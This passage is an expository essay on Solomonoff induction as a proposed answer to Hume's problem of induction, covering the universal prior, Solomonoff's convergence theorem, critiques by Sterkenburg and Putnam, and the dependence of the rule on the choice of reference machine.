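# Solomonoff induction as an answer to Hume's problem of induction, and its use in AI alignment

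## What did Hume ask, and what rule did Solomonoff propose?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes a weighted average of what those programs print next. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. No computer can carry out the rule exactly, so it serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Some of its advocates also claim that it settles the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for this at length in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Sterkenburg (2026) goes through the same mathematics in *Solomonoff Induction* and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

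### Hume's argument

People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking loaves always have. Hume accepted that everybody reasons this way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and again in a shorter version of 1748, he asked what this reasoning is based on.

Henderson's encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's answer as a chain of premises. Reasoning from past loaves to the next one assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity principle. Hume asked what argument could support this principle, and he recognised only two kinds. A demonstrative argument, the kind found in geometry and arithmetic, proves what nobody can deny without contradiction. It cannot establish the uniformity principle, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change", and anyone can imagine a loaf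 that looks right and poisons the eater. The other kind of argument appeals to experience, reasoning that nature has been uniform up to now and so will continue to be. But this is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it assumes the uniformity principle and is circular. If neither kind of argument supports the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the old loaves to the new one.

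Hume attributed inductive inference to custom. After often finding heat with flame, we come to expect heat when we see flame, and we cannot help this any more than we can help feeling love or hatred. Henderson notes that scholars disagree about whether Hume also meant that such expectations are unjustified, or only that reason does not produce them. A proposed solution has to address the first, harsher reading.

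The point about contradiction shows that nobody can demonstrate that the next loaf *will* nourish, but Henderson observes that it does not rule out a demonstration that the loaf will *probably* nourish. Any answer to Hume that uses the mathematics of probability depends on this possibility, and must also explain where the probabilities come from.

Induction raises two questions, which inductive rule to follow and why any such rule deserves trust. Granting that nature is uniform does not answer the first, because nature could be uniform in many ways. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a man called Fred who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number is 4 if the houses are numbered consecutively, and 5 if the builder skipped every later number that is not prime. Both patterns are regular. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called the problem of choosing between such patterns the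 "new riddle of induction". Hume's problem is the second question, which could remain unanswered even if an exact formula settled every case like Fred's.

### Bayesian updating and the choice of a prior

Solomonoff's rule is a case of Bayesian updating. This method starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is its weight before any data arrive. When data arrive, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave those data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these new values.

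Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with prior probability 1/2 for each, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin would do this with probability 1/8 and a two-headed coin with probability 1, so the probability that the coin is fair is now 1/9 and the probability that it is two-headed is 8/9. The probability of heads on the next throw is therefore 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1, or 17/18.

The updating formula follows from the axioms of probability, but it doesn't specify the priors. Suppose a source of 0s and 1s has produced twenty 1s in a row. The probability that the next digit is also a 1 depends heavily on the priors.

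The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that each trial is independent and has the same unknown chance of success, and he spread the prior evenly over all values of that chance from 0 to 1. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty 1s in a row, that is 21/22, or about 95.5%. Spreading the prior evenly over all *strings* of 0s and 1s of a given length looks just as impartial, but then the probability of another 1 is exactly 1/2, even after a billion 1s. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this second prior because someone who used it would never learn from experience. The advice to treat all possibilities alike therefore doesn't determine a prior until someone specifies what counts as one possibility.

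Laplace's prior covers a continuum of chances, so it gives each single value a prior probability of zero, including the value at which the source always produces 1. As a run of 1s grows, the rule of succession assigns an increasing probability to the next symbol being 1. But the hypothesis that *every* symbol is a 1 stays at probability zero, because updating only multiplies its prior. Rathmanner and Hutter call this failure the confirmation problem and treat it as a main reason to look for a better prior.

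In a doctoral thesis on universal prediction, Sterkenburg takes up the philosopher Colin Howson's remark that a Bayesian argument for expecting the future to resemble the past is circular in the way Hume described, because the prior gives extra weight to the kinds of resemblance the reasoner already expected. A prior is in this sense an inductive assumption, something a method takes for granted about the world before seeing data. Sterkenburg counts it as a merit of the Bayesian approach that it shows exactly where this assumption lies. Many Bayesians hold that nobody can give a prior an absolute justification, but Solomonoff looked for a single prior that would work for every problem.

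### Simplicity as program length

Two old maxims conflict over which theories to keep. Epicurus, the Greek philosopher born around 341 BC, taught that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the data. A follower gave the example of a dead body seen from far off. The cause might be poison, disease or an attack, and all of these remain possible until someone takes a closer look. But keeping every theory becomes a problem if they all deserve equal belief. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It might be one o'clock, or it might be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it might be ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands forward as a joke. If these explanations deserved equal belief, the watch would be useless. The opposite maxim is Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, which in its common form is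 to keep only the simplest theory that fits the data.

A prior can give every hypothesis some weight, as Epicurus wanted, and give simpler hypotheses more weight, in the spirit of Ockham. This requires a measure of simplicity that applies to any hypothesis.

The measure came from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, such machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Some of them are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. An ordinary computer does the same when it runs a program, except that its memory is limited.

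We choose one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce the object. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A thousand random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. These lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, which causes difficulties that a later section discusses.

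Solomonoff reached this idea by way of Carnap, who taught at the University of Chicago when Solomonoff studied physics there. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would determine, on logical grounds alone, a number for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) uses Carnap's notation to state the problem as finding c(a, T), the degree to which a long sequence T confirms that the sequence a will follow. Solomonoff also kept Carnap's view that one can predict directly from data without first formulating scientific laws, but he disliked how Carnap assigned the starting probabilities, which depended heavily on the language used to describe the world.

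Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, describe an exchange at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of predicting how a sequence continues, given its start. McCarthy then wondered whether, if a machine printed the start of the sequence and kept going, its continuation would be a reasonable guess. The conversation got no further, but it contained nearly all of Solomonoff's rule except a way to choose among the many machines that print the same beginning.

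In a 1960 report, Solomonoff proposed that a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits gets probability 2^(−n). His 1964 paper developed this into four "models" of induction. He wrote in the abstract that the first model was likely, but not certain, to be equivalent to the other three, and that he presented few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity, the length of a sequence's shortest description, while trying to define what makes a sequence random. It is now called Kolmogorov complexity, though for Solomonoff it had been a by-product of his work on induction. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous and gave the definition used today.

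### The universal prior

The definition uses a reference machine U that reads its input one bit at a time and prints its output one symbol at a time, without erasing any of it. Let x be the data so far. Rathmanner and Hutter define the universal prior M(x), the weight of the string x before any evidence, as follows.

Suppose that some program of at most L bits generates the data. There are 2^L strings of exactly L bits, and with Epicurus in mind one gives each of them the same weight, 2^(−L). Run every string on the machine, discard those whose output does not begin with x, and add up the weights of the rest. A program that needs only l bits to do its work turns up many times in this sum, because the remaining L − l bits can be anything at all. It turns up 2^(L−l) times, to be exact, so it contributes 2^(L−l) × 2^(−L) = 2^(−l) in total. With L at 5, for instance, a 3-bit program accounts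 for 4 of the 32 strings, or 1/8 of the weight. The arbitrary limit L has dropped out, and one can let it grow without bound. To avoid counting the same program twice, the final sum includes only minimal programs, those that no longer produce x if one cuts off the last bit:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

The preference for short programs follows from treating all long strings alike, so it did not have to be added separately. Equal treatment alone does not make a prior useful, since Carnap's useless prior also treated all strings alike. Carnap's prior spread its weight evenly over the data, whereas Solomonoff's prior spreads it evenly over the inputs of a machine that produces the data.

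Gács and Vitányi describe the same quantity with coin flips. Suppose a fair coin supplies the machine's endless input, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the first l flips spell out a particular l-bit program is 2^(−l), so M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. This description also avoids a problem in the 1960 report. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if each gets the weight 2^(−n), every length adds 1 to the total and the sum is infinite. Solomonoff fixed this with an extra factor that shrank as strings grew longer. M doesn't need that factor because it is the probability of an event, which cannot exceed 1.

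The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1, given the data x, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so for the example of twenty 1s we will assume that a 10-bit program prints 1s forever and a 16-bit program prints twenty 1s and then a 0. The second program is longer because it has to specify where the break comes. The first has weight 2^(−10) and the second 2^(−16), a ratio of 2^6, or 64 to 1. If we ignore all other programs, M(x) is the sum of the two weights and M(x1) is the first weight alone, so the rule predicts another 1 with probability 64/65, about 98.5%. If the next bit is a 1, the 16-bit program is permanently ruled out. But the full sum also includes a program that prints twenty-one 1s and then a 0, and others like it for every longer run, so the rule never becomes certain.

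The example changes if we add another 16-bit program, which prints twenty 1s and then runs forever without printing anything else. Its output begins with x, so it counts towards M(x), but it contributes to neither M(x1) nor M(x0). The probability of a 1 falls to 64/66 and that of a 0 is 1/66, for a total of 65/66. The missing 1/66 is the probability that no further symbol follows. Such programs exist on any universal machine, and they are why M is only a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may be less than 1. According to Gács and Vitányi, this bothered Solomonoff, who preferred to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 and argued the point with Levin for years. In this example, rescaling restores the probability of a 1 to 64/65. But in the full theory, a program can approximate M from below, getting closer and closer without ever overshooting, and rescaling removes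 this property.

Every program so far has been deterministic, but the rule also applies to a world with real chance in it, because M has a second form that uses probabilistic environments. An environment is a source of data with definite probabilities, and ν(x) is the probability that environment ν gives to the string x. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities, and the second form is the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x). The sum includes every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision, as well as semimeasures that programs can only approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this mixture equals M up to a constant factor.

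Feeding coin flips to a deterministic machine lets it model random sources. For example, a 6-bit program that copies the rest of its input to the output behaves exactly like a fair coin. It starts with 16 times the weight of the 10-bit program that prints only 1s. But it must read a 1 for each 1 it prints, and each one it reads halves its weight. After four 1s the two programs have equal weight. After twenty, the program that prints only 1s has 65,536 times the weight of the copying program, so the rule favors it without needing to be given whether the source is random.

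In *A General System for Machine Learning*, a short introduction to the 1964 paper, Vitányi judges that Solomonoff's results "partially resolve" the old problem of finding a valid prior, since his prior can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and call their prior "completely objective". Once someone fixes the reference machine, Solomonoff's rule gives an exact answer to the first of the two questions, for Fred's street and for every other sequence.

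Hume's question is harder to answer. The 10-bit program and the 16-bit program both fit the twenty 1s perfectly, so the odds of 64 to 1 between them were the same before the first symbol arrived. The observations eliminated other programs and made the fair coin less probable, but the preference for another 1 over a change at the twenty-first place comes entirely from the six-bit difference in program length. That leaves the question of why this difference should count for so much in predicting the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter think a leaning towards simplicity is common sense and should be "entirely uncontroversial", and add that nobody could get through an ordinary day without it. Hume said much the same about custom, but did not regard it as an argument. In the thesis, Sterkenburg classes the preference for short programs as one more inductive assumption. The advocates have a better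 reply in a theorem Solomonoff proved later, which shows that the rule's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment.

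## Does the proof that the rule learns every computable pattern answer Hume?

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his rule's errors on data from any computable environment add up to a finite total, however long the data continue. Its predictions therefore converge to the correct ones for this very large class of sources. The proof takes only a few lines when the sequence involves no chance. It is sound, but it shows much less about whether Hume's next loaf of bread will nourish us than its advocates claim.

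### The bound on errors

We assumed earlier that a 10-bit program prints 1s forever. For any run x of 1s, however long, M(x) includes this program's weight, so it is always at least 2^(−10), or 1/1024. This is an example of dominance, which means that a mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its members gives it.

M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to each symbol of x as it arrived. Whenever the rule gives the true next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves. Eleven such steps would bring it down to 1/2048 or lower, which is below the floor. So at most ten such steps can occur in the whole infinite sequence, and someone who always bets on the symbol to which the rule gives the higher probability will lose at most ten bets.

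The general version uses log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and almost zero for a probability close to 1. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss on x is −log₂ M(x). If a program of K bits produces the sequence, M(x) is at least 2^(−K), so the total loss is at most K bits. With K at 10, the rule can give the true symbol a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, and 0.99 or less at most 689 times. The limit is finite for every threshold below 1, so the probability of the true symbol converges to 1.

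The argument holds even when the pattern is hard to see. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th digit in the binary expansion of π, which few people would recognise. No other method could do much better in general. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) that each 0 or 1 can reveal at most one bit about its source, so a predictor may need about K symbols to learn a K-bit pattern. The bound therefore allows many errors when the source is complicated, and if the shortest program is a million bits long, the rule may make a million errors.

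Solomonoff's 1978 theorem also covers sources that involve real chance. If μ is the true source, dominance means that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), up to a constant factor, and the rule's probabilities converge to those of μ instead of to certainty. The squared differences between the rule's probability and μ's for each symbol, summed over all symbols and steps, have an expected total of at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant, where ln 2 is about 0.69. For a source whose weight in the mixture is exactly 2^(−10), the bound is 6.93, so the rule's probability for a 1 will be off by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps on average.

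The convergence result is good enough to act on. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, by Hutter, shows that if any betting scheme is profitable on average in the long run, a gambler who bets according to the mixture will eventually profit too. The convergence holds with probability 1, which still allows exceptions. According to Chernov and colleagues, the rule's probabilities keep oscillating around the true ones on some individual sequences that are random by the standard definition.

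### Can the rule learn that all ravens are black?

Rathmanner and Hutter's philosophical case starts from the fact that Laplace's rule of succession cannot confirm universal laws. Under that rule, after n black ravens, the probability that the next k will all be black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a thousand black ravens, this gives 99% for the next ten and about 0.1% for the next million. The probability that all future ravens will be black stays at zero, however many black ravens have been seen.

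One repair is to put half of the prior on the hypothesis that every raven is black and spread the other half evenly, as Laplace did. The probability that all ravens are black then rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, or 99% after a hundred. Rathmanner and Hutter object that this singles out one law. If "all ravens are black" gets its own share of the prior, "exactly half of all ravens are black" may deserve one too, and it is unclear where to stop. The universal prior settles this by giving some weight to every proportion that a program can compute.

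It also drops Laplace's assumption that the observations are independent. If each black raven is recorded as a 1, M of the run shrinks as the run of 1s grows, but it cannot fall below the floor, so it approaches a positive limit. This limit is the total weight of the programs that print 1s forever, which is the prior probability that every symbol is a 1. The probability of this law given the data is the limit divided by the current value of M, so it approaches 1. Rathmanner and Hutter extend the result to a stream of mixed objects, some ravens and some not. If the true source is computable and never produces a non-black raven, the rule's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1.

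The probability need not rise at every step, however. Nicod's criterion is the principle that a black raven always counts in favour of "all ravens are black". In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that under M a black raven would, at some steps, lower the probability of this law. This happens infinitely often for a deterministic computable sequence, but only finitely often if M is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

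*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes this conflict to a flaw in the criterion, and supports this with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose there are two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence that a white one exists. The example is convincing, so violating the criterion doesn't count against Solomonoff's rule.

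So the universal prior does better than Laplace's at learning laws. But the convergence result assumes that every raven will be black. If the millionth raven will be white, the rule still assigns the same probabilities until then, so it gives an increasingly high probability to a false generalization. Hume asked what reason we have to think that every raven will be black, rather than that a white one will eventually appear.

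### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning seem to rule out any general method of learning. They state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets. For example, among all strings of 0s and 1s that start the same way, as many continue with a 0 as with a 1, so any way of guessing the next digit is right for half of them.

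Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the theorems treat an orderly world as no more likely than random noise. They call this "misguided" and absurd in any real situation. Our world is full of structure, so a method that exploits structure will do better. They say Solomonoff's rule requires only the assumption that some structure exists, without specifying which kind.

Part of this reply is correct. Averaging over all strings with equal weight is itself a choice of prior, the one that Carnap rejected, and is the same as assuming that a fair coin generates the data. A fair coin is a computable source, so if the world were like that, Solomonoff's rule would converge to predicting 1/2, which is the best anyone could do. The theorems therefore do not contradict Solomonoff's.

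But this reply does not answer Hume, because everything we know about the structure of the world comes from past observation, and relying on that structure to continue is the inference he questioned. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves report the charge of circularity against Tom Mitchell's similar proposal to assume that a hypothesis that fits enough training examples will also fit unobserved ones. The assumption that the world has structure that will persist is open to the same charge.

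### Does the bound account for the uniformity of nature?

Rathmanner and Hutter's most direct answer to Hume concerns the errors still to come. Chernov and colleagues proved that after data x of length n, the expected total of future errors is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant.

Here K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the true source μ given the data x as extra input, and K(n) is the length of the shortest program that produces the number n.

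Their example is a source that shows the same picture over and over, 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. Specifying a typical random picture of this kind takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After one showing, however, a program can copy the picture from the data and only needs an instruction to repeat it. K(μ|x) is then close to zero, and the new bound allows only a few more errors.

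Rathmanner and Hutter write that the bound on future errors "does not assume" Hume's uniformity principle "but rather accounts for it". If the future resembles the past, K(μ|x) is small and few errors remain. Otherwise, K(μ|x) is large and the bound is weaker.

But K(μ|x) depends on the true source, which the predictor does not know. One source might repeat the same picture forever, while another repeats it a thousand times and then switches to an unrelated picture. Their data are identical for the first thousand showings, yet K(μ|x) is a few bits for the first source and more than six million for the second. Someone who has watched all thousand showings and knows the theorem can conclude that few errors lie ahead if the picture stays the same and that there may be millions if it changes, which Hume could have accepted. The bound does not assume uniformity, but without uniformity it gives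 no assurance that future errors will be few. Rathmanner and Hutter concede in the same passage that nobody can know in general whether the future will be like the past.

A defender could answer that the rule gives very little weight to the source that switches pictures, because that source's program has to contain a second picture. That is true, but that low weight comes from the prior, and nobody has yet given a reason to trust the prior on this point.

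Hume's question about the next loaf concerns a single prediction, but the bounds also limit only the total error, not when it occurs. A short program can print a million 1s and then 0s forever. On data from this source, the rule assigns a higher and higher probability to another 1 and is then wrong at step 1,000,001. This single mistake is well within the theorem's limit. Chernov and colleagues note that because M covers so many sources, nothing useful can be proved about the quality of its predictions at a particular step. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, likewise describes the bounds on total and future error as strong and those on single predictions as weak.

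After a run of n 1s, the rule's probability that the next bit is 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints n 1s and then a 0 has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits. Round numbers have short programs, so the rule gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this looks strange, but they see some sense in being cautious at simple numbers, which turn up more often in nature and technology. They add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen, and averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks in probability at simple numbers.

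After some long runs of 1s, Solomonoff's rule gives a 0 a much higher probability than Laplace's rule does. Suppose that 20 bits are enough to specify the number 10^100. After a run of 10^100 1s, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next digit is 0 at about 10^(−100), while Solomonoff's puts it at roughly one in a million. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. Both rules are guaranteed to converge, so convergence gives no reason to prefer one of these probabilities to the other.

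### Does the theorem justify a preference for simplicity?

The weights in the universal prior lack support, but they would have it if one could show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Some writers on Solomonoff's theory suggest that the 1978 theorem shows this. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs their argument. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, in that they give higher probability to data with shorter programs, and the theorem proves that they are reliable in essentially every case. These writers conclude that predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable, and that Occam's razor therefore leads to the truth.

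Sterkenburg's objection relies on a representation theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013, which shows that two definitions give exactly the same class of predictors. In the familiar definition, a universal machine receives coin flips as input, and each choice of machine yields a different predictor. The other definition does not use program length. Its predictors are mixtures of all the sources that a program can at least approximate from below. Each source can have any positive weight, as long as a program can compute the weights and their total does not exceed 1.

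Someone could give 90% of the prior weight to one bizarre hypothesis that takes ten thousand bits to state in any ordinary programming language, and divide the remaining 10% among all the others. By the representation theorem, the resulting predictor is a Solomonoff predictor for some reference machine, on which the bizarre hypothesis has a short program. Like every other Solomonoff predictor, it is reliable in every computable environment.

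In a 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the coin flips fed to the machine need not be fair. If the coin lands on 1 two-thirds of the time, a program of six 1s has a weight of about 0.088, while a program of three 0s has a weight of about 0.037, so shorter programs no longer always have more weight. But varying the machine still yields the same class of predictors, with the same guarantee.

All of these predictors are reliable because of dominance. The proof needs only that the predictor gives the true source some positive weight w. Its total log loss then exceeds that of the true source by at most log₂(1/w) on average. This holds for a Bayesian mixture over any countable list of hypotheses, whether or not it favors simple ones. A Bayesian who considers only ten hypotheses will also converge to the truth if it is among the ten. Solomonoff's list contains every computable source, so his inductive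 assumption is that the source is computable. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument for Occam's razor shows only that predictors which assume computability are reliable if computability holds.

Hutter partly answers this by arguing that 2^(−K(ν)) is the best general choice of weights. A larger weight on the true source gives a smaller bound, and he argues that any other reasonable choice gives bounds that are about the same or worse. But "about the same" means up to a constant, which can be very large, and the preferred weights depend on the reference machine. The predictor that favors the bizarre hypothesis has equally good bounds, up to a constant, if we measure program length on its own machine. Sterkenburg's objection therefore stands. The theorem shows the benefit of including every computable source, but it gives no separate reason to expect simple sources to be true.

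### How weak is the assumption of computability?

Defenders can give up the argument for simplicity and keep the theorem. Their best reply is then that the one remaining assumption, that the data come from a computable source, is so weak that hardly anyone could reasonably reject it. Hutter argues that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision, at least in the probabilities they assign. Rathmanner and Hutter think that computable sources include essentially any conceivable natural environment.

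The assumption is far weaker than Hume's uniformity principle as usually understood. A pattern in which bread nourishes only on prime-numbered days is computable, and so is one in which bread turns to poison in the year 2100. The assumption also allows for chance, because only the probabilities need to be computable. Even a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number causes little difficulty, since computable numbers can approximate the bias as closely as one likes.

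Sterkenburg doubts that computability belongs in a description of nature. Computability concerns what people can work out by following a procedure, and he thinks decades of debate over whether physical processes must be computable have not produced support for imposing it on the world. The success of computable theories in physics is evidence in the ordinary sense. But concluding from it that nature will always be computable means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it cannot be part of an answer to Hume.

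A further difficulty is that the assumption of computability is weak. Any finite series of observations is the beginning of some computable sequence. After a thousand nourishing loaves, tomorrow's loaf could be nourishing or poisonous in a computable world. Computability restricts only how the series continues forever, so it can support a claim about the long run, which is what Solomonoff proved. The probability that the rule gives to tomorrow's loaf being nourishing depends on the weights, and the representation theorem shows how freely one can choose them without losing the guarantee.

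So the theorem doesn't answer Hume's question about the next loaf, but it does show that if the world is computable, a single method will eventually predict it well. Laplace's rule has no comparable guarantee for data that are not independent trials. Sterkenburg suggests that computability would be more plausible as an assumption about our methods of prediction than about nature. If every method people can devise must be computable, one could try to show that Solomonoff's rule predicts about as well as any of them, whatever the world is like, but the obstacle is that the rule itself is not computable.

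## Can a rule that is uncomputable and depends on a chosen machine guide real prediction?

One defence of Solomonoff's rule assumes nothing about nature. It compares the rule with other methods of prediction and proves that none of them does much better, whatever the data turn out to be. The proof is short and correct, but it applies to the original rule, which nobody can run, and every version a computer can run loses the guarantee.

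### A defence that assumes nothing about nature

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but he tried to show that it will succeed if any method does. His "straight rule" predicts that an event will keep happening about as often as it has so far. If that frequency settles in the long run, the rule will find it. This is a weak kind of success. In the sequence 101010…, the straight rule finds that half the symbols are 1s, but anyone who notices the alternation can predict every symbol.

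Sterkenburg considers a stronger version of Reichenbach's idea, in which the rivals are all the computable predictors. Suppose we give each rival a positive weight and predict with the weighted mixture. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of a rival with weight w. If a rival with weight 2^(−10) has a total log loss of 300,000 bits over a million symbols, the mixture's is at most 300,010 bits.

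Unlike the earlier error bounds, which compared the rule with the true source of the data, this one doesn't involve a source and holds for every sequence, including uncomputable ones. But it covers only the total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's predictions need not converge on every sequence where some rival's do. And if all the rivals predict badly, the mixture may too. Still, even someone who accepts Hume's argument would have a reason to use a method that nearly matches every available alternative.

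### Putnam's diagonal argument

The defence limits the rivals to computable predictors because people cannot use any others. By the same standard, the mixture must also be computable. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in a 1963 critique of Carnap's inductive logic that no such method can be computable.

For every computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p fails to learn. The sequence is built one symbol at a time, forever. If p gives a probability of 1/2 or less to the next symbol being a 1, that symbol is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The predictor then sees the symbol and makes its next prediction. Each step is a calculation, so a program that contains p can print the whole sequence. But p never gives the true next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, while a computable predictor that runs the program loses nothing.

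Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. It first gives a 1 probability 1/2, so the construction makes the first symbol a 1. The rule then gives another 1 probability 2/3, so the second symbol is a 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the third symbol is a 1. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore the simple alternating pattern 101010…. We could repair the rule by mixing in a program that prints this sequence, but the repaired predictor is also computable, so the same construction produces another sequence that defeats it.

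Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The mixture of all computable predictors learns every such pattern, so it is not computable. To run it, a program would have to list all the computable predictors and leave out the programs that never finish on some input, and no program can identify all of those.

### How close can a computer get to the rule?

The mixture in Levin's version of the theory includes programs that get stuck. A computer can then approximate M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for more and more steps, and each time it finds a minimal program whose output begins with x, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never decreases and approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing. M is one of the semimeasures that programs can approximate this way, so it belongs to the class it dominates, and Putnam's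 argument doesn't apply to it directly.

Predictions, however, are ratios, M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio can rise or fall as its numerator and denominator grow. In the example of twenty 1s, suppose the search first finds the 10-bit program that prints 1s forever, so the estimated probability of another 1 is 100%. When the search finds the 16-bit program that prints a 0 next, the estimate falls to 64/65. If it then finds another 16-bit program that continues with a 1, the estimate rises to 65/66.

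Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can approximate the predictions from below. If one existed, we could apply it to longer and longer runs of 1s until it showed that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the rule learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then add a 0, add 1s until the method again showed a probability above 1/2, add another 0, and continue in the same way. The resulting sequence is computable, but at infinitely many places the rule gives a 1 more than half the probability where the next symbol is 0. The rule would then fail to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

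Solomonoff induction's predictions are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Putnam's argument still applies if we expand the class of possible methods to include every limit-computable predictor, and Sterkenburg shows that it also applies at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

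Anyone making a prediction must stop the search at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails to predict some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, the method cannot be used.

### Grue and the choice of machine

Uncomputability matters more because each reference machine gives a different ideal to approximate. Our example gave 64-to-1 odds for another 1 because the program that prints only 1s was six bits shorter than the one that switches to a 0. Another universal machine could swap the lengths of the two programs. On that machine, the same twenty 1s would give another 1 a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%.

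Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary language in the 1950s. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for the next one. Grue seems more complicated than green because English has a basic word for green but not for grue. If a language instead had basic words for grue and "bleen" (observed and blue, or unobserved and green), its speakers would have to define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", and green would seem more complicated to them. Choosing a reference machine likewise amounts to choosing which concepts are basic, and so which hypotheses count as simple.

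The usual reply begins with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, a string's Kolmogorov complexity on one differs from its complexity on the other by at most c bits, where c depends on the machines but not on the string. Each machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol therefore shrinks to zero as the data grow.

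But the theorem sets no limit on c. A constant of 6 bits is enough for the reversal from 64/65 to 1/65. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, which is a small program, a hypothesis's weights on the two machines can differ by a factor of 2^1000. Sterkenburg points out that for any fixed sequence, we can choose machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like.

Averaging over machines does not remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a prior over all universal machines, so that training data can shift weight towards the machines that best predict that data. Young proves that every such average equals an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some single machine. The average also needs starting weights for the machines, and Young acknowledges that the results depend on these weights just as the original rule depends on its machine.

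### Two replies that conflict

Defenders can still say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. If the data come from a computable source, the rule's predictions on each machine converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so converge to each other. On some sequences two versions of the rule never agree, but a computable source produces such sequences with probability zero.

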